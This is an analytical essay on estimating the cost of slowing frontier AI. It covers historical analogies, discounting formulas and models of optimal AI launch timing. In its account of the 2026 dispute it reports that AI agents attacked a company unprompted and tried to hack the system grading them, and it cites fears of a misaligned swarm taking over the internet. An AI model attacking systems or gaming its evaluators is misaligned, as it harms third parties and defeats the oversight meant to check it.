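# Historical technology analogies as guides to the costs of delaying frontier AI development

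## The dispute over slowing AI and the past technologies it invokes

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Since 2023, and much more forcefully since September 2026, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether to slow that work down. A slowdown would delay or prevent some of the medicines, scientific results and income that the models would otherwise produce. Nobody can observe these losses in advance, so people on both sides estimate them from technologies that governments once slowed, stopped or left alone.

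A typical estimate of the cost of slowing AI compares it to what we did to nuclear power. In *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, Meigs uses Germany as the example. Germany once led the world in building safe nuclear plants, he writes, but began to phase out its 19 operating reactors in 2002 and closed the last of them in 2023. High energy prices followed, and the economy has struggled for years. By this reasoning, Americans who block AI data centers would bring a similar loss on themselves.

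The source case is the past technology that supplies the lesson or the number, here German nuclear power. The target case is the situation to which the speaker applies it. For Meigs, that is the building of American data centers, while for someone who uses his argument to oppose slowing AI, it is frontier AI itself. The cost of a delay also depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the delay. The phase-out cost German consumers the difference between the price they paid for electricity and the price they would have paid had the reactors stayed open. That difference is smaller than the whole rise in prices, because Germany also lost most of its Russian gas in 2022 and would have paid for that even if the reactors had stayed open.

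"What we did to nuclear power" can refer to reactors that American utilities never built or to working reactors that Germany shut down, and each case needs its own counterfactual. Some writers go straight to a total death toll. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* cites "the historical precedent" for its claim that slowing AI would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions. Readers can test such a toll only if they know which technology, delay and counterfactual it is based on.

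### The dispute of September to December 2026

The idea of deliberately slowing AI reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months, which they did not do. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the milder possibility that leading developers might agree to limit the annual rate of growth in frontier capability.

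The present dispute began after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned publicly that the current rate of progress could kill everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), then gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

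Pacing, as he uses the word, leaves training and technical progress running. Companies take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
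2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei claims that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. This claim does not quantify the reduction, and an opponent who puts the original risk near zero will see almost no benefit. The intended uses of the time are more specific. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tests that powerful models cannot evade, and operational improvements such as better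 monitoring and sandboxing.

Some of what Amodei says also supports the case against slowing AI. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later. If a slowdown delays such cures by a year, some people will die in that year who would otherwise have lived.

Amodei judges the pause that others proposed in 2023 by what anyone would have done with the time. He argues that the models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He regards current models as a gold mine of insight. His point about timing is sound. A pause in 2023 might have delayed every later model by some months without lengthening the interval that matters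 to him, between models worth studying and models too dangerous to get wrong. But it would also have given those months to legislatures, which needed them because they move slowly. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello.

Other laboratory heads soon backed him. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters of a slowdown, though they do not share a plan for one. Their companies did not visibly slow down. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports Altman's endorsement and cites a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had kept releasing advanced models.

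The U.S. and Chinese governments, which matter most to any agreement, both objected, for nearly opposite reasons. President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the world, so Beijing had some grounds for treating the proposal as aimed at China.

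Smaller AI firms fear that a slowdown would keep today's leaders ahead. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind the best and that an industry-wide freeze would let today's leaders take the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made the same complaint about a "privately coordinated slowdown". Four consumers of AI products sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow development.

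On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a safety document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its four layers are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

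The proposals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He asked instead for legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

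The speed limit is a waiting period, which Amodei likens to a control rod in a reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller internal experiments continue and will recover part of the lost time, so the postponement may delay progress by less than its full length.

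Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people and revising those limits as confidence in safety techniques grows. It also wanted developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work.

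Amodei's second essay drew criticism from both sides. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had devoted pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants more caution than Amodei does, asked him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei thinks it would, the dispute is about feasibility, and the record of past treaties is the relevant evidence. If not, his case rests on the benefits that a pause would forgo and on his confidence that safe development is possible.

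Legislation will fall to a new Congress. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Democrats take control of both houses in January. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI.

### Pause, pacing, licensing and ban

A delay is any policy or agreement that makes a capability arrive later than it otherwise would. These measures vary widely in severity, so a past case may resemble one but have little in common with the rest.

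A pause, or moratorium, stops a stated activity for a time. Pauses differ in which activity they stop and for how long. Anthropic held back one pretraining run for a matter of weeks. Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama, has pressed for a far larger pause, in which the United States and China would agree to stop training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. Meeting that condition could take anywhere from a year to thirty years.

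Pacing slows capability gains while development continues. Under the checkpoint scheme NDTV Profit describes, a developer whose model crosses a set capability threshold would have to show that the model is safe in specified respects before developing it further or deploying it. A developer with the evidence ready would lose little time. Historical parallels are hard to find; the columnist in TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* could think only of arms as a technology whose course governments had directly restrained.

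Licensing before release lets developers build a product but lets a regulator keep it off the market. Amodei had already asked in June 2026 for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The closest past example is drug approval, where a company may spend years developing a drug but cannot sell it until an agency approves it.

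A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Some opponents argue that only a worldwide police state could enforce such a ban on AI. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes several of these warnings but argues that regulation would more likely stifle AI alone while the rest of society continued as before.

Germany's nuclear exit belongs with the bans because the government set out to close working plants permanently. Whatever costs resulted built up over two decades. Citing them against a six-week postponement or a 90-day wait treats a permanent ban as if it were comparable to a short delay. One could defend the comparison by arguing that temporary restrictions tend to persist and expand, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

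### Three families of source case

Most of the past technologies invoked in this dispute are nuclear technology, biotechnology, or the internet and social media. Opponents of a slowdown cite nuclear technology to argue that fear and heavy regulation can deprive a country of a safe and useful technology for decades. Both sides cite biotechnology. Opponents point to lives lost because crops and medicines arrived late, while supporters point to a short research pause in the 1970s, after which scientists resumed work under safety rules. Supporters also cite the internet and social media to argue for early action, since governments that waited for proof of harm then had to regulate entrenched companies and habits.

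Each family can also be read a second way, and nuclear power shows this best. David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, used it as a model for regulating AI in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear firms set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had experts from each firm inspect the others' plants. Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. He concedes in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that "there are no perfect mirrors". The institute reviewed how firms ran their reactors, so it is a closer precedent for Amodei's embedded evaluators than for a limit on speed. Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear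 power plants* (2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI went further and wanted model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power are separate analogies, though speakers conflate them. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against an AI treaty from the record of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear states when that treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Judging the treaty by that count requires an estimate of how many countries would have the bomb without it. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine looks like restraint by comparison. It is less clear how much of that restraint came from the treaty, and the Free Beacon piece gives most of the credit to American power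 and security guarantees.

In biotechnology, supporters of a slowdown prefer to cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of then-new DNA research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with helping to keep research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks, but adds that while scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, commercial rivals rarely do. Both sides also cite medicines. An opponent of licensing points to the patients who waited for a drug, while The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) lists drug manufacture, with banking and nuclear energy, among the dangerous industries that governments rightly regulate.

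The early internet developed under unusually permissive law. Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* cites Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and Supreme Court rulings that gave online speech strong protection; generative AI has no equivalent shield. The internet industry's first decade offers a good argument for leaving AI alone, while the argument that rules came too late draws mostly on later years, when social media companies had billions of users.

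## What a delay costs and how to calculate it

A past technology usually provides evidence about only one cost of a delay, such as the deaths of patients while a regulator reviewed a drug. A full account includes at least four costs and two gains, which affect different people.

### What belongs in the account

The most familiar harm from delay is that benefits arrive late. If a cancer drug arrives in 2032 instead of 2030, patients who fall ill after 2032 lose nothing, but those who died in between lose everything the drug would have given them. So even when society eventually gets a benefit, some people, most of them old or sick, can miss it entirely. Late income does less damage, because a household that becomes richer two years behind schedule loses only two years of extra income.

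Some benefits never come. A company may go bankrupt during the delay, engineers may move to other fields, or a temporary rule may stay in force for decades. Much of this loss falls on people who were children or not yet born when the delay began. They seldom complain, because they never see the product they are missing.

People also use substitutes while they wait, and these may do harm. When a nuclear reactor is delayed, people who live near a coal plant breathe smoke they could have avoided. For frontier AI, the substitutes are human labor and the models already on sale, with whatever errors and security holes they have.

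A firm or country that waits can also lose ground to rivals, which hurts the firm's shareholders and workers or the country's citizens. Much of this loss is a transfer, since the rival gains what the other side loses, so it would be a mistake to count all of it in a worldwide total. It harms the world as a whole if the rival is more careless or would use its lead to dominate others, as Amodei fears China would.

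The harms that a delay avoids offset its costs. For frontier AI, these harms range from fraud to human extinction, and the people spared include many in countries that had no say in the decision. A delay also gives developers time to learn how to align their models and legislators time to learn what needs a rule. Rivals who did not slow down can read the published research too, so they benefit from this knowledge without having delayed their own work.

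### The basic formula

Suppose a technology that arrives on schedule would yield benefits for many years. Economists add up these benefits, giving less weight to later ones, to get a single number called the present value, V. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away is multiplied by e^(−rt). At 3% a year, a benefit worth 100 in ten years is worth about 74 today.

A delay of D years that moves the entire stream later multiplies its value by e^(−rD). The cost is the difference:

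cost = (1 − e^(−rD))V

With r at 3% and D at two years, this comes to 5.8% of V. If a share f of the benefits also never arrives, only (1 − f)e^(−rD)V remains, so the cost rises to:

cost = [1 − (1 − f)e^(−rD)]V

With f at 10%, the same two-year delay loses about 15% of V. Permanently losing 6% of the benefits is about as bad as getting all of them two years late, so a small error in f can matter more than a large error in the length of the delay.

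The formulas assume a constant discount rate, r, that is higher than the growth rate of the benefits, g. If benefits start at b a year, their present value is b/(r − g), which is finite only when r is larger than g. If benefits grew by 10% a year forever, g would exceed any ordinary discount rate. V would then be infinite, and the cost of a delay could not be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of it.

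They also assume that the delay doesn't change the shape of the stream, so the world stays two years behind forever. That may be too pessimistic, because knowledge and hardware can accumulate during a delay and allow faster progress afterwards (called catch-up or overhang). If catch-up is complete and immediate, only the benefits of the first D years are lost, and the cost falls to (1 − e^(−(r − g)D))V. With r at 3% and g at 2%, a two-year delay then costs 2.0% of V instead of 5.8%. Past delays are the main evidence for whether a permanent lag or full catch-up is closer to the truth.

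### How much risk a delay must remove

Now suppose the technology may cause a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, with probability p. Going ahead on schedule is worth (1 − p)V. If a delay lowers the probability by x, going ahead later is worth (1 − p + x)e^(−rD)V. The delay pays when the second amount is larger, which rearranges to:

x > (1 − p)(e^(rD) − 1)

The formula gives the reduction in risk that would justify Amodei's "extra year or two". With r at 3%, D at two years and p at 10%, the delay must lower the risk by about 5.6 percentage points, from 10% to 4.4%. A single 90-day wait would have to lower it by about 0.7 points. The table gives the reduction needed for a two-year delay under other assumptions.

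| Discount rate | Risk 1% | Risk 10% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | cannot pay | 1.8 points | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 3% | cannot pay | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 5% | cannot pay | 9.5 points | 8.4 points | 5.3 points |

In the first column, even a delay that removed the whole risk would cost more than it saved. This is true whenever p, the risk of catastrophe, is below 1 − e^(−rD), which is 5.8% for a two-year delay at a 3% discount rate. So two people who agree on every cost of delay can still disagree about the policy if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%.

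Permanent losses make the condition much harder to meet. The required reduction in risk becomes (1 − p)(e^(rD)/(1 − f) − 1). In the example with a 10% risk, no reduction could justify the two-year delay once f passes about 4.4%. On these numbers, showing that delays tend to destroy even a twentieth of a technology's benefits would be nearly enough to establish the case against slowing AI.

The formula is unfair to delay in another respect. It treats V as everything at stake, and postpones all of it. A catastrophe would also destroy what people already have, and a pause in AI development does not postpone that. Call the value of life without advanced AI W. Leaving aside the small extra value of living through the waiting period before a catastrophe, the required reduction is then:

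x > (1 − p)(1 − e^(−rD))V / (e^(−rD)V + W)

If W is as large as V, the two-year delay needs to remove only 2.7 points of risk instead of 5.6. W is negligible if you expect AI to make life a hundred times better, but it dominates if you expect benefits similar to the internet's.

### Counting future people

Some writers have estimated the cost of delay directly, without relying on a past case. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because they differ in whom they count.

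In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space around us. He assumed that it has roughly ten trillion stars and that about ten billion people could live around each, so every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades removes a minute fraction of the total, while extinction removes all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

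By the same reasoning, a two-year delay that starts from a 10% risk is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about two parts in a billion. This assumes that future people count in full and that their distance in time does not matter. At a discount rate of 1%, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its face value, and the remaining billion years contribute almost nothing. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism forum, notes that writers often use its title phrase for the loss from extinction, although it originally meant the cost of delay.

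Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will come to exist anyway. If nobody alive when he wrote could benefit from settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a huge disaster but one comparable with hunger and disease. If some of them might live long enough to share in the benefits, they have a strong reason to want the technology before they die.

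### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out that last case in detail. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the risk of extinction, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when p is below 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

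A second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate s. For a launch at time t, expected life-years are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁

The first term is the years lived before launch, and the second is the years lived afterwards by people who survive both the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero shows that it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. With a starting risk of 5%, it is then best to launch at once; with 20%, to wait eight months; and with 50%, to wait 9.4 years. If safety work instead halves the risk every year, the best wait from a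 starting risk of 20% is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is about 3%.

This is close to the break-even formula with the death rate in place of the discount rate. If the risk starts at 10%, a two-year delay must lower it by about 4.5 percentage points, which is close to the 5.6 points required at a 3% discount rate. But the model's death rate is too high for short delays. Its constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of some eight billion. The real rate is lower because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. At that rate, the two-year delay needs to lower the risk by only a little over one point. And if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching becomes best once the risk falls to about 6%, rather than about 19%,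 though this threshold would rise slowly as today's population aged. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to wait longer than the model's results suggest.

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. For a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, it was eight months. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3%, it rises to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, it drops to zero, and if he then lets each extra year of life matter less than the one before, it rises to 1.1 years. He says that a medical breakthrough that greatly extended life without superintelligence could push the best launch date back considerably, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

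His most elaborate models divide time into phases before and after the first deployable system, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until AGI arrives. The pace then rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the year after that. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately if possible and then wait 1.3 years before launching it, which is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

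Amodei's complaint about the pause proposed in 2023 relied on the same idea. Its weak point is the assumption that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. If a system can do serious damage while its developers are still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, rushing to build it and then pausing may bring the danger sooner.

People who are old, sick or poor gain more from an early AI launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while a comfortable 25-year-old can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom therefore concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching earlier.

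### Replies to the person-affecting estimate

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom first objects to counting only people alive today, especially from a writer who had done so much to draw attention to future generations. He adds that the model counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. He suggests that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but his objection about consent doesn't depend on it. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, and he says the paper he is criticizing never mentions consent.

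The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* places no value on anyone who might be born later, and readers of the online version argued about this restriction. One reader was right to point it out, but also wrote that any earlier generation, reasoning this way, would have staked the human race on a faint hope of immortality. That doesn't follow from the model, because with 40 years of life to lose and 1,400 to gain, a gamble is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 3% of the time, and an alchemist's elixir never had close to that chance.

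Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his final opinion and that he had examined it as one part of a more complicated ethics. He also argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed to plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

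The reply about indifference seems correct, and it lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. If all future generations together count as much as everyone now alive, and a short delay does not harm those generations, the required reduction is about half what it is when only people now alive count. If future generations together count nine times as much, it is about a tenth.

### Growth against extinction

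In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. The best policy is to use the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which in this case is ten. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Under these assumptions, they should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times yearly consumption.

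How long that takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, people would use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If satisfaction levels off faster, as many economists assume, they would stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not start under either assumption. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures.

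In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. The coefficient γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and when γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
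| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble. Longer life justifies a far larger one, because extra years and the risk of death are measured in the same units. Anyone using these results to argue that slowing AI is very costly should therefore focus on medicine and explain why AI would halve the death rate. Evidence of faster economic growth supports the argument only weakly.

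Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and no medical progress, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and future people would live longer too. His calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

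These models show when the benefits are worth the risk. They do not give the cost of waiting, because they assume that the risk never falls with time. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until safety investments have lowered the risk as far as they can. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error that had made the code stop at local optima. In the corrected results, a pause was worthwhile in some cases where the original results had shown none.

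*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should. If so, the head of an AI company may sincerely judge a launch worthwhile when the risk is too high for everyone else.

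### Waiting for information

So far the calculation has counted only one benefit of delay, which is making the technology safer. A delay can also help by revealing whether the technology is safe, provided that someone is prepared to act on the findings. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it is greatest when one of the choices cannot be undone.

Suppose that life without advanced AI is worth 100 and that successful AI would add another 100. A finished system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would destroy everything. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 200, or 180. Waiting two years without learning anything lowers that to about 175 at a 3% discount rate. But suppose a test during those two years would reveal any flaw, and the developers would then abandon a flawed system. People would then keep the original 100 even if the system was flawed, which raises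 the expected value of waiting to about 185. Waiting is then better than launching now, even though nobody has made the system safer. If the test would miss more than about half of flawed systems, launching now is better.

Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed in 2023 that adopting a transformative technology later can be best when some of the harm it causes is irreversible.

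New information about risk can justify a shorter wait as well as a longer one. Bostrom added tests to his model of the period after AGI arrives. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a test can expose a very dangerous system but hardly distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing improved the expected outcome over the best fixed launch date in all eight of his scenarios, by up to 3.6%. In one scenario, it lengthened the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowered the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allowed an earlier launch, and the average risk rose slightly.

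Waiting can also be irreversible, because people who die during the wait cannot benefit from what comes later, and the wait may never end. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive development into military programs or less scrupulous countries, or become a permanent ban. He thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when a leading developer uses up its own lead on safety work, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and most likely under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, since development could not continue anywhere.

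In the worked example, waiting two years for a perfect test was worth about 185, and launching now was worth 180. Launching now is the better choice if there is more than about a 6% chance that the wait becomes permanent.

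## How decision-makers choose a past case

Anyone estimating how likely a delay is to become permanent, or how much of a technology's benefit it will destroy, has to rely on earlier technologies. The estimate depends heavily on which one comes to mind.

Political scientists have studied this kind of choice mostly in decisions about war, especially the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that three past events can account for those decisions. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went to war anyway. In Korea, American troops drove back a communist invasion, but China joined the war when they neared its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces surrounded and defeated a French army. According to online reading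 notes on the book, officials learned from Munich not to appease an aggressor and from Korea to escalate gradually. They gave less weight to the warning from Dien Bien Phu.

Dien Bien Phu seemed the best match for the war the United States faced in Vietnam in 1965. It had happened in the same country, against much the same opponent, only eleven years earlier. But it was a French battle, and the American officials of 1965 had lived through the Second World War and Korea as their own country's wars.

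### What comes to mind

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) breaks analogical reasoning into three steps. A person retrieves a past case from memory, matches its features to the present situation, and infers further similarities, such as in how things will turn out.

People often fail to think of a relevant past case, even when they remember it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. In one experiment, the students had first memorized three stories, including one about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once, because a large force would set off the mines on any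 single road. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the answer. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 did, and 12 of the 15 said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

The groups in that experiment were tiny, but the pattern held up in later ones by the same researchers. Across these experiments, Pedone (2001) puts the success rate at about 10% for people who read no story and 30% for those who read a very different-looking one. A hint added roughly another 50 percentage points. So people often know a useful case but don't think of it until somebody points it out. In a public dispute, that person has usually already taken a position.

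Policymakers tend to choose past cases that are vivid and easy to recall. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reviews the research on foreign policy. The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that officials relied on the first comparison that came to mind and didn't test whether it was relevant. The political scientist Robert Jervis found in 1976 that they seldom looked at several analogies before settling on one. Later studies found that people favor recent events over older ones and failures over successes. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, describes leaders who, short of time, used simple analogies from events they remembered. Legislators in 2026 have all lived through the rise of social media, but hardly any of them remember the arrival of antibiotics.

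### Why a case seems to fit, and what it pushes out

Irrelevant details can make a past case look apt. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported three experiments on this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated made-up players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position. In the third, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis, and incidental similarities to past crises influenced their recommendations. The samples are small, but the coaches and sportswriters knew football well, so expertise does not seem to protect much against this effect.

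The cost of a past delay depends on how long it lasted, what people used in the meantime and whether the lost benefits came later. The most visible similarities between nuclear power and AI are that both need huge buildings that many neighbors don't want and that some experts have warned of catastrophe from each, but neither similarity helps estimate what a delay would cost.

People notice deeper mismatches to some extent. Gick and Holyoak gave some students a story in which the general splits up his army to stage a parade for the whole country to see. His solution is the same as in the fortress story, but his problem is quite unlike the doctor's. When told that the story might help, 49% of these students still found the answer, compared with 76% of those who read the fortress story and 8% of those who read no story.

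In that experiment the solution happened to be right. In another, students first had to work out how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 went on to suggest spreading the doctor's rays out over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21. Spreading the rays out is useless, because it affects the healthy tissue as much as the tumor. The students may have known this, since the instructions told them to write down even ideas they later rejected.

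People given a good analogy also come up with fewer other ideas. Students who read the fortress story offered an average of 1.17 other proposals for treating the tumor, compared with 2.12 among those who read no story. Just 2% of those who read the fortress story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who read no story. This may be harmless when the analogy has already led to the right answer, but a policymaker, unlike the experimenters, doesn't know whether it has.

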